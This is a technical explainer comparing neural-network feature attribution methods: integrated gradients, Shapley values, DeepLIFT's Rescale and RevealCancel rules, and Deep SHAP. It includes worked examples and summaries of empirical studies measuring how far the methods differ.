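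| Gradient times input, zero baseline | $k_i$ | $(2, 1)$ |

Gradient times input uses the derivative at the input, so its entry here differs from the paper's. The paper says that the method keeps only the first-order term of each feature, which would be true if it used the derivative at the baseline. For $x_1^2$ at $x_1 = 2$, the first-order term at zero is 0, while gradient times input gives 8, twice the output.

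The paper also proves that all the interaction terms for a set of features add up to the set's Harsanyi dividend, a quantity from game theory that measures what a group achieves beyond the contributions of its smaller subgroups. The Shapley value splits each dividend equally among the set's members, so it depends only on the total for each set, while integrated gradients also depends on how that total breaks down by exponents.

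The paper proposes three principles for judging the methods. A feature should get all of its own independent effect, an interaction should go only to the features involved in it, and those features should share all of it. The principles rule out occlusion, which assigns the same interaction several times. They don't distinguish integrated gradients from the Shapley value, because both satisfy all three.

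The framework also needs a Taylor series that converges at the input. ReLU networks have kinks, so the paper suggests using softplus networks to understand them. The minimum has no Taylor series at $(0, 0)$. A smooth function's series can also fail to converge. For example, the sigmoid's series around zero converges only for weighted sums smaller than $\pi$ in absolute value. Beyond that range, integrated gradients and the Shapley value are still well defined on a logistic regression, but the sums of shares do not converge.

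### How large the gap is in practice

Feng and colleagues tested how much of the gap comes from training a network. They generated 10,000 samples from a known additive function of five features, added noise and fitted a ReLU network. The two methods agree exactly on the true function, but a fitted network only approximates it and can mix features in its hidden units. At 100 random inputs, with the middle of the feature range as the baseline, the methods gave slightly different attributions, but Feng and colleagues did not consider the differences substantial.

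They repeated the test with a function of eight features that includes the terms $x_1 x_2$, $0.5\,x_3 x_4^2$ and $2\max(x_5, x_6)$. This time the methods differ even on the true function, and fitting a network did not make the differences substantially larger. They present these results as histograms without summary statistics, but we can bound the true gaps because every feature lies within 1.5 of its baseline value. By the exponent rule, the gap on $0.5\,x_3 x_4^2$ is at most 0.28. On $2\max(x_5, x_6)$ it can reach almost 1.5 when both features rise by about 1.5, because integrated gradients then attributes the term's whole increase of 3 to the slightly larger feature, while the Shapley value splits it almost equally. Their conclusion that the differences are "not excessively big" is therefore hard to accept for inputs where $x_5$ and $x_6$ are nearly equal.

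Hama and colleagues compared how well the methods rank features. Their network predicts the invariant mass from 16 measurements of a pair of electrons in a collision at CERN. An insertion test starts from the baseline and switches features to their input values in order of attribution. A deletion test starts from the input and switches features to their baseline values. A higher score means the ranking puts the features with large effects first.

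| Comparison | Test | Shapley version | Integrated gradients version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel SHAP and integrated gradients | insertion | 18.54 | 18.29 |
| Kernel SHAP and integrated gradients | deletion | 16.75 | 16.32 |
| Cohort Shapley and its gradient version | insertion | 10.21 | 9.73 |
| Cohort Shapley and its gradient version | deletion | 9.18 | 8.84 |

In the first comparison, integrated gradients scores 1 to 3 per cent below Kernel SHAP, which approximates the Shapley value. This suggests the two methods rank features about equally well on this network. It does not show that their attributions are close, since very different numbers can produce the same ranking.

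The second comparison uses a different game, cohort Shapley, in which the worth of a set of features is the average prediction over all data points that resemble the input on those features. It uses only real data points, never mixed inputs. Its multilinear extension would give exact Shapley values but takes too long to compute with many features, so Hama and colleagues fill in the cube with a faster function that gradually lowers the weight of data points that do not resemble the input. This function has the same values at the corners but is not exactly multilinear, and it scores 4 to 5 per cent lower.

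They also prove that, with many features, the function that is faster to compute is nearly multilinear over most of the cube's volume. But integrated gradients uses only the diagonal, and most of the change to be explained happens on the part of the diagonal that the proof doesn't cover. The proof covers the region where the other data points have almost no weight, and the weighted average there is already close to its final value. The test scores are therefore better evidence that the approximation works.

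On a chemistry dataset with 1,024 features, exact cohort Shapley values were infeasible to compute. The gradient version with 50 steps took about half a second per molecule and scored 0.318 on insertion. Estimating the Shapley values from half a million samples took 75 seconds and scored only 0.149. With this many features, sampling noise can harm a ranking more than replacing the Shapley value with integrated gradients does.

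The gap can be much larger when features are strongly correlated. Ward and colleagues trained a tree ensemble on 600 points in two clusters along the diagonal, where the two features are nearly equal. They compared Shapley values, averaged over these points as baselines, with their extension of integrated gradients to models with jumps. For inputs on the diagonal, both methods gave the two features about equal credit. They then added 200 training points spread over the whole square and kept the same baselines. The Shapley value gave the first feature up to six times as much credit as the second, while the integrated gradients attributions changed relatively little.

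Ward and colleagues explain that the Shapley value relies on mixed inputs far from the clusters, where data are scarce and the model's predictions are uncertain. They recommend the straight line unless there is a particular reason to choose another path. But the added points also improved the model's fit to the true pattern away from the diagonal, so the change in the Shapley values was not just noise. If features can change one at a time, the model's behaviour at those mixed inputs is relevant, and integrated gradients misses most of it.

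## Deep SHAP and DeepLIFT as a chain of small Shapley values

DeepLIFT gives the same attributions as integrated gradients on each individual unit, but it matches the discrete Shapley value only in special cases. Researchers still often describe it as a fast approximation of Shapley values, because one can build DeepLIFT by computing exact Shapley values for each small part of a network and chaining them together. The result usually isn't the Shapley value of the whole network.

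### Additive feature attribution

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, place DeepLIFT and the Shapley value in one class, which they call additive feature attribution methods. A method in this class explains a prediction with a simple linear model,

$$g(z) = \phi_0 + \sum_i \phi_i z_i$$

where $z_i$ is 1 if feature $i$ is present and 0 if it is absent, and $\phi_i$ is the attribution. For DeepLIFT, a present feature has its input value, an absent one has its baseline value, and $\phi_0$ is $f(x')$. By completeness, $g$ then equals the model's output when all the features are present.

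Any list of attributions can supply the $\phi_i$, so two methods can both belong to the class and still disagree. Integrated gradients is not among the six methods that Lundberg and Lee list, but it fits the definition as well as DeepLIFT does.

Lundberg and Lee also claim that only the Shapley value has three further properties. Local accuracy means that $g$ equals $f$ at the input, and missingness means that absent features get zero. Consistency means that if adding a feature raises the output at least as much in one model as in another, whichever other features are present, its attribution is at least as large in the first model.

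Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT both lack consistency. Applied in both directions, consistency requires two models to have equal attributions if their outputs match at the baseline, the input and all the mixed inputs. When the features go from 0 to 1, $x_1 x_2$ and $x_1^2 x_2$ have the same outputs at all these points, but integrated gradients gives $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12)$ for the first and $(\tfrac23, \tfrac13)$ for the second. DeepLIFT can even give different attributions for two networks that compute the same function everywhere.

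Sundararajan and Najmi give a counterexample to the uniqueness claim. Their method switches the features on in one fixed order and gives each feature the change it causes in the output. For $x_1 x_2 x_3$, with all three features going from 0 to 1 in that order, it gives $(0, 0, 1)$. This method has all three properties, yet it is not the Shapley value. Excluding it requires adding symmetry, which means that features with identical roles and values get equal attributions. Lundberg and Lee had dropped symmetry from an older theorem because they thought it was redundant.

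### Building the Rescale rule from exact Shapley values

Most networks consist largely of two kinds of parts, weighted sums and nonlinearities with one input. Both have simple Shapley values.

For a weighted sum $z = b + \sum_i w_i x_i$, the Shapley value of input $i$ is $w_i(x_i - x'_i)$. Dividing this value by the change in the input gives the multiplier $w_i$.

A nonlinearity $y = A(z)$ has only one player, so that player gets the whole change, $A(z) - A(z')$. Dividing by the change in $z$ gives

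$$\frac{A(z) - A(z')}{z - z'}$$

These are the multipliers of DeepLIFT's Rescale rule. Lundberg and Lee's method, Deep SHAP, passes them backward through the network with DeepLIFT's chain rule. So with a single baseline, Deep SHAP and DeepLIFT are the same on any network built from these two kinds of parts.

Deep SHAP and DeepLIFT can differ on parts with several inputs, such as max pooling. Lundberg and Lee compute the exact Shapley values of a maximum in about $n^2$ steps instead of $2^n$. In their example, three men answer 5, 4 and 0 questions correctly, and the group earns one dollar for each correct answer in the highest score, or five dollars in total. Either of the first two men could have earned the first four dollars, so they split them. Only the first man could have earned the fifth, so he keeps it. The Shapley values are therefore $(3, 2, 0)$, while a rule that credits only the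 largest value gives $(5, 0, 0)$.

Lundberg and Lee asked 52 people to divide the money, and the answers agreed much better with the Shapley values than with DeepLIFT. This is evidence about what people consider fair between partners, but only weak evidence about how to explain a pooling layer in an image classifier.

### Why exact parts do not make an exact whole

Chaining exact Shapley values can give the wrong Shapley values even for a single unit. For $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1)$ at $(2, 1)$ with a zero baseline, the Shapley values of the weighted sum are 2 and 1, and the ReLU's Shapley value is its entire change of 2. Chaining them gives $(\tfrac43, \tfrac23)$, but the Shapley values of the whole unit are $(\tfrac32, \tfrac12)$.

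*An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016), an earlier paper by Lundberg and Lee, helps explain the error. It describes DeepLIFT's attributions as the Shapley values of a linearised network, which replaces each nonlinearity with the straight line through its values in the baseline run and the input run. In the example, the ReLU goes from 0 at $z = -1$ to 2 at $z = 2$, so the line is $\tfrac23(z + 1)$ and the linearised unit computes $\tfrac23(x_1 + x_2)$.

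| Features switched on | Output of the unit | Output of the linearised unit |
|---|---|---|
| neither | 0 | 0 |
| $x_1$ | 1 | $\tfrac43$ |
| $x_2$ | 0 | $\tfrac23$ |
| both | 2 | 2 |

The linearised unit is correct at the baseline and the input but wrong at both mixed inputs, which the Shapley value also uses. *Explaining Models by Propagating Shapley Values of Local Components* (Chen, Lundberg and Lee, 2019) also attributes the approximation to this linearisation. The Rescale rule computes the nonlinearity's contribution exactly, then passes it back as if the nonlinearity were linear.

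The table also gives the size of the error. The Shapley values of a difference between two games are the differences between their Shapley values. DeepLIFT's error is therefore the Shapley value of a game in which the worth of a set is the linearised output minus the true output. In the example, the worth is $\tfrac13$ for $x_1$ alone, $\tfrac23$ for $x_2$ alone and 0 for both. The error for $x_1$ is

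$$\tfrac12 \cdot \tfrac13 + \tfrac12\left(0 - \tfrac23\right) = -\tfrac16$$

which is indeed $\tfrac43 - \tfrac32$. The error for $x_2$ is $+\tfrac16$.

This holds at any depth, as long as the network consists of weighted sums and single-input nonlinearities. DeepLIFT equals the Shapley value if the linearised network is correct at every mixed input. Otherwise, the two are equal only if the errors happen to cancel.

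*Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) therefore classifies DeepLIFT as a biased estimator of the discrete Shapley value. The network, the input and the baseline determine DeepLIFT's error, whereas a sampling method's error shrinks as it runs the model more often.

### Products of three features

Deep SHAP splits each product of two factors equally when both start at zero, so its attributions for $x_1 x_2 x_3$ depend on how the network groups the multiplications, as they did for LRP. In Sundararajan and Najmi's version, all three features go from 0 to 1. Deep SHAP gives $(\tfrac14, \tfrac14, \tfrac12)$ for $(x_1 x_2)\,x_3$ and $(\tfrac12, \tfrac14, \tfrac14)$ for $x_1(x_2 x_3)$, while the Shapley value of the whole function is $\tfrac13$ for each feature.

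Deep SHAP uses the exact Shapley values for every multiplication here, and the attributions in both results add up to 1. But the three features play identical roles and get unequal attributions, so Deep SHAP violates symmetry as well as implementation invariance.

The numbers follow from the orders in which the features can switch on. The last feature to switch on gets the whole output, and each feature is last in two of the six orders. Treating $x_1 x_2$ as one player excludes the two orders in which $x_3$ comes between $x_1$ and $x_2$. In the remaining four, $x_3$ is last twice and $x_1$ and $x_2$ are each last once, so $x_3$ gets $\tfrac12$ and the other two get $\tfrac14$ each.

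### The RevealCancel rule

Shrikumar and colleagues designed DeepLIFT's second rule, RevealCancel, to come closer to the Shapley value. The Rescale rule sees only the total change in a unit's weighted sum, so it can miss inputs that cancel each other. RevealCancel adds up the positive contributions to this change, $\Delta^+$, and the negative ones, $\Delta^-$, and treats the two sums as players in a game. The positive player's Shapley value is

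$$\Delta y^+ = \tfrac12\big[A(z' + \Delta^+) - A(z')\big] + \tfrac12\big[A(z' + \Delta^+ + \Delta^-) - A(z' + \Delta^-)\big]$$

The terms are the positive player's effects when it comes first and when it comes second. Swapping the plus and minus signs in the superscripts gives the negative player's value, $\Delta y^-$. Each player's value then passes back to the inputs in its group in proportion to their contributions.

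The rule gives the Shapley value for the minimum of two features, which a network can compute as

$$\min(x_1, x_2) = x_1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$$

At $(5, 1)$ with a zero baseline, $x_1$ contributes 5 to the weighted sum inside the ReLU and $x_2$ contributes $-1$. The two players' values are

$$\Delta y^+ = \tfrac12(5 - 0) + \tfrac12(4 - 0) = 4.5, \qquad \Delta y^- = \tfrac12(0 - 0) + \tfrac12(4 - 5) = -0.5$$

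The network subtracts the ReLU from $x_1$, so the attribution to $x_1$ is $5 - 4.5 = \tfrac12$ and the attribution to $x_2$ is $0 - (-0.5) = \tfrac12$.

Under the Rescale rule, the ReLU's ratio is $\tfrac44 = 1$, so the ReLU passes back 5 to $x_1$ and $-1$ to $x_2$. After the subtraction, the attributions are $(0, 1)$, the same as for integrated gradients.

RevealCancel is exact here because each player is a single feature. It need not be exact when several features share a sign, as these examples with a zero baseline show:

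| Function and input | Rescale | RevealCancel | Discrete Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\min(x_1, x_2)$ at $(5, 1)$ | $(0, 1)$ | $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12)$ | $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12)$ |
| $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1)$ at $(2, 1)$ | $(\tfrac43, \tfrac23)$ | $(\tfrac43, \tfrac23)$ | $(\tfrac32, \tfrac12)$ |
| $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - x_3)$ at $(1, 1, 1)$ | $(1, 1, -1)$ | $(\tfrac34, \tfrac34, -\tfrac12)$ | $(\tfrac56, \tfrac56, -\tfrac23)$ |
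| $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2 - 1)$ at $(2, 1.5)$ | $(0, 0)$ | $(\tfrac12, -\tfrac12)$ | $(\tfrac12, -\tfrac12)$ |

In the second row, both contributions are positive, so RevealCancel has only one player and reduces to Rescale. In the third row, RevealCancel only halves the error of Rescale, because it switches $x_1$ and $x_2$ together and so leaves out the orders in which $x_3$ comes between them, as the bracketed product did.

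The last row shows why Shrikumar and colleagues sometimes prefer Rescale. The unit stays at zero, and they want it to pass back nothing if its inputs are only noise. RevealCancel passes back $\tfrac12$ and $-\tfrac12$ because $x_1$ alone would have activated the unit. The Shapley value gives the same result, so the objection is to the Shapley value itself rather than to how well RevealCancel approximates it.

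In their test on simulated DNA, one of the network's outputs had to detect sequences that contained two particular patterns. This task resembles taking a minimum, because neither pattern is enough alone. Gradient times input, integrated gradients and Rescale occasionally failed to assign relevance to one of the patterns. Using RevealCancel in the final, fully connected layer corrected this. Keeping Rescale in the earlier convolutional layers gave less noisy attributions than using RevealCancel everywhere.

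### Many baselines and chains of models

Lundberg and Lee originally used the average input as Deep SHAP's only baseline. Chen and colleagues compute attributions separately for many baselines drawn from the data, then average the results. They do this because a Shapley value that fills in absent features from the data is an average of discrete Shapley values.

*Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* extends the chain to separate models that feed into each other. For example, a bank's model takes in a credit score and a fraud score, which two other companies compute with their own models. The bank attributes its decision to the two scores and sends each company the attribution for its score. Each company then divides that amount among the original features in proportion to their attributions for the score. Nobody has to reveal a model this way, whereas computing the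 Shapley values of the whole pipeline requires running all three models on mixed inputs.

If the method used for each model is complete, the attributions at each stage add up to the total change in the final output, because each company only redistributes the attribution it receives.

The rule passes back nothing when an intermediate score is the same for the applicant and the baseline. Suppose one company computes $x_1 - x_2$ and the bank applies a sigmoid to it. At $(100, 100)$ with a zero baseline, the score is 0 for applicant and baseline alike, so both features get zero. An applicant whose recent late payment exactly offset a long credit history would see no credit or blame for either. On the same function, the Shapley value was $(0.5, -0.5)$ and DeepLIFT gave $(25, -25)$.

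### Measured error on trained networks

In *Explaining Deep Neural Networks with a Polynomial Time Algorithm for Shapley Values Approximation*, Ancona, Öztireli and Gross (2019) measured how far several fast methods are from the discrete Shapley value. They used root mean squared error to measure the size of the differences and rank correlation to measure how similarly two methods order the features.

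| Task | Network | Features | Reference values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity of Parkinson's disease | fully connected | 18 | exact, for 100 test samples |
| Patterns in DNA | two convolutional layers, one dense layer | 200 positions | sampled, for 50 sequences |
| Handwritten digits | LeNet-5, a convolutional network | 784 pixels | sampled, for 50 images |

The exact values took 262,144 model runs per sample. For the digits, Ancona and colleagues used 6 million runs, which took about four hours.

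They compared integrated gradients, occlusion and DeepLIFT with their own method, Deep Approximate Shapley Propagation (DASP). DeepLIFT records two values for each unit, one from the baseline run and one from the input run. DASP estimates the mean and variance of each unit's value when a random set of $k$ features is present, and passes these estimates through the network. It does this with and without feature $i$, for several values of $k$, and averages the differences in output. It therefore includes the mixed inputs that DeepLIFT leaves out. For 18 features, it needs at most 324 combinations of a feature and a set size.

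DASP came closer to the reference values than the other fast methods on all three networks. On the DNA task, the most accurate backward-pass method was DeepLIFT with the mixture of rules that Shrikumar and colleagues recommend. This supports their claim that RevealCancel can bring DeepLIFT closer to the Shapley value. Ancona and colleagues call the backward-pass methods "fast but coarse" approximations. They plot the errors as curves without printing the values, so the ranking of the methods is clearer than the typical size of DeepLIFT's error.

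They left Deep SHAP out because they consider it equivalent to Rescale with a fixed zero baseline. The two are equivalent for weighted sums and ordinary nonlinearities, but LeNet-5 also has max-pooling layers, where Deep SHAP as Lundberg and Lee define it uses exact Shapley values. The digit results for Rescale may therefore not apply to Deep SHAP.

Being far from the Shapley value is an error only if the Shapley value is the target. More than one method has completeness, symmetry, linearity, continuity and zero attribution for irrelevant features, although Ancona and colleagues argue that the Shapley value should be the target because they believe it is the only one. Another method with all five properties splits each feature's change into two steps and treats the steps as players. For $x_1^2 x_2$ at $(1, 1)$, it gives $(\tfrac{7}{12}, \tfrac{5}{12})$ instead of the Shapley value's $(\tfrac12,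 \tfrac12)$. Integrated gradients, which is the limit of this method as the number of steps grows, can be far from the discrete Shapley value without being wrong.

Chen and colleagues measured the error of the DeepLIFT rules on a single unit,

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 + x_3 + x_4 + 100)$$

with a zero baseline and 100 random inputs whose features lay between $-1{,}000$ and $1{,}000$. A variant called RevealCancel-Mean had a much smaller mean absolute error than Rescale and a somewhat smaller one than RevealCancel. As its name suggests, the variant appears to split the contributions at their mean instead of at zero. This would make it exact on any unit with two unequal contributions, including the second row of the table above. The test cannot show how errors accumulate over several layers.

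Other evaluations measure whether attributions find important features. Lundberg and Lee deleted pixels to turn images of an 8 into a 3, and found that methods closer to the Shapley value changed the log-odds more. They used only 20 images. The DeepLIFT versions also explained the layer before the softmax, while Kernel SHAP explained the final output, so the test does not isolate the effect of approximating the Shapley value better.

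*Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* says that its method is biased, and its main experiments test usefulness and speed. In one, a convolutional network extracts features from images of digits and a tree ensemble uses them to decide whether the digit is a zero. Deleting each method's top 10 per cent of pixels changed the prediction about as much for the chained method as for IME, a sampling estimator of the Shapley value, and more than for Kernel SHAP. The chained method was also about ten times faster. Since IME and Kernel SHAP both estimate the Shapley value, their different scores show that sampling noise and software settings can matter as much as DeepLIFT's bias. For high-stakes decisions, the paper still suggests running a method with stronger guarantees to completion, or using an inherently interpretable model.

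More recently, Stiller and colleagues found that the correlation between integrated gradients and Shapley values varied widely between models and grid sizes, so close agreement on one network is weak evidence of close agreement on another. Anyone who needs Shapley values from DeepLIFT can check a few predictions against Shapley values estimated from many samples, using the same network, baseline and output.
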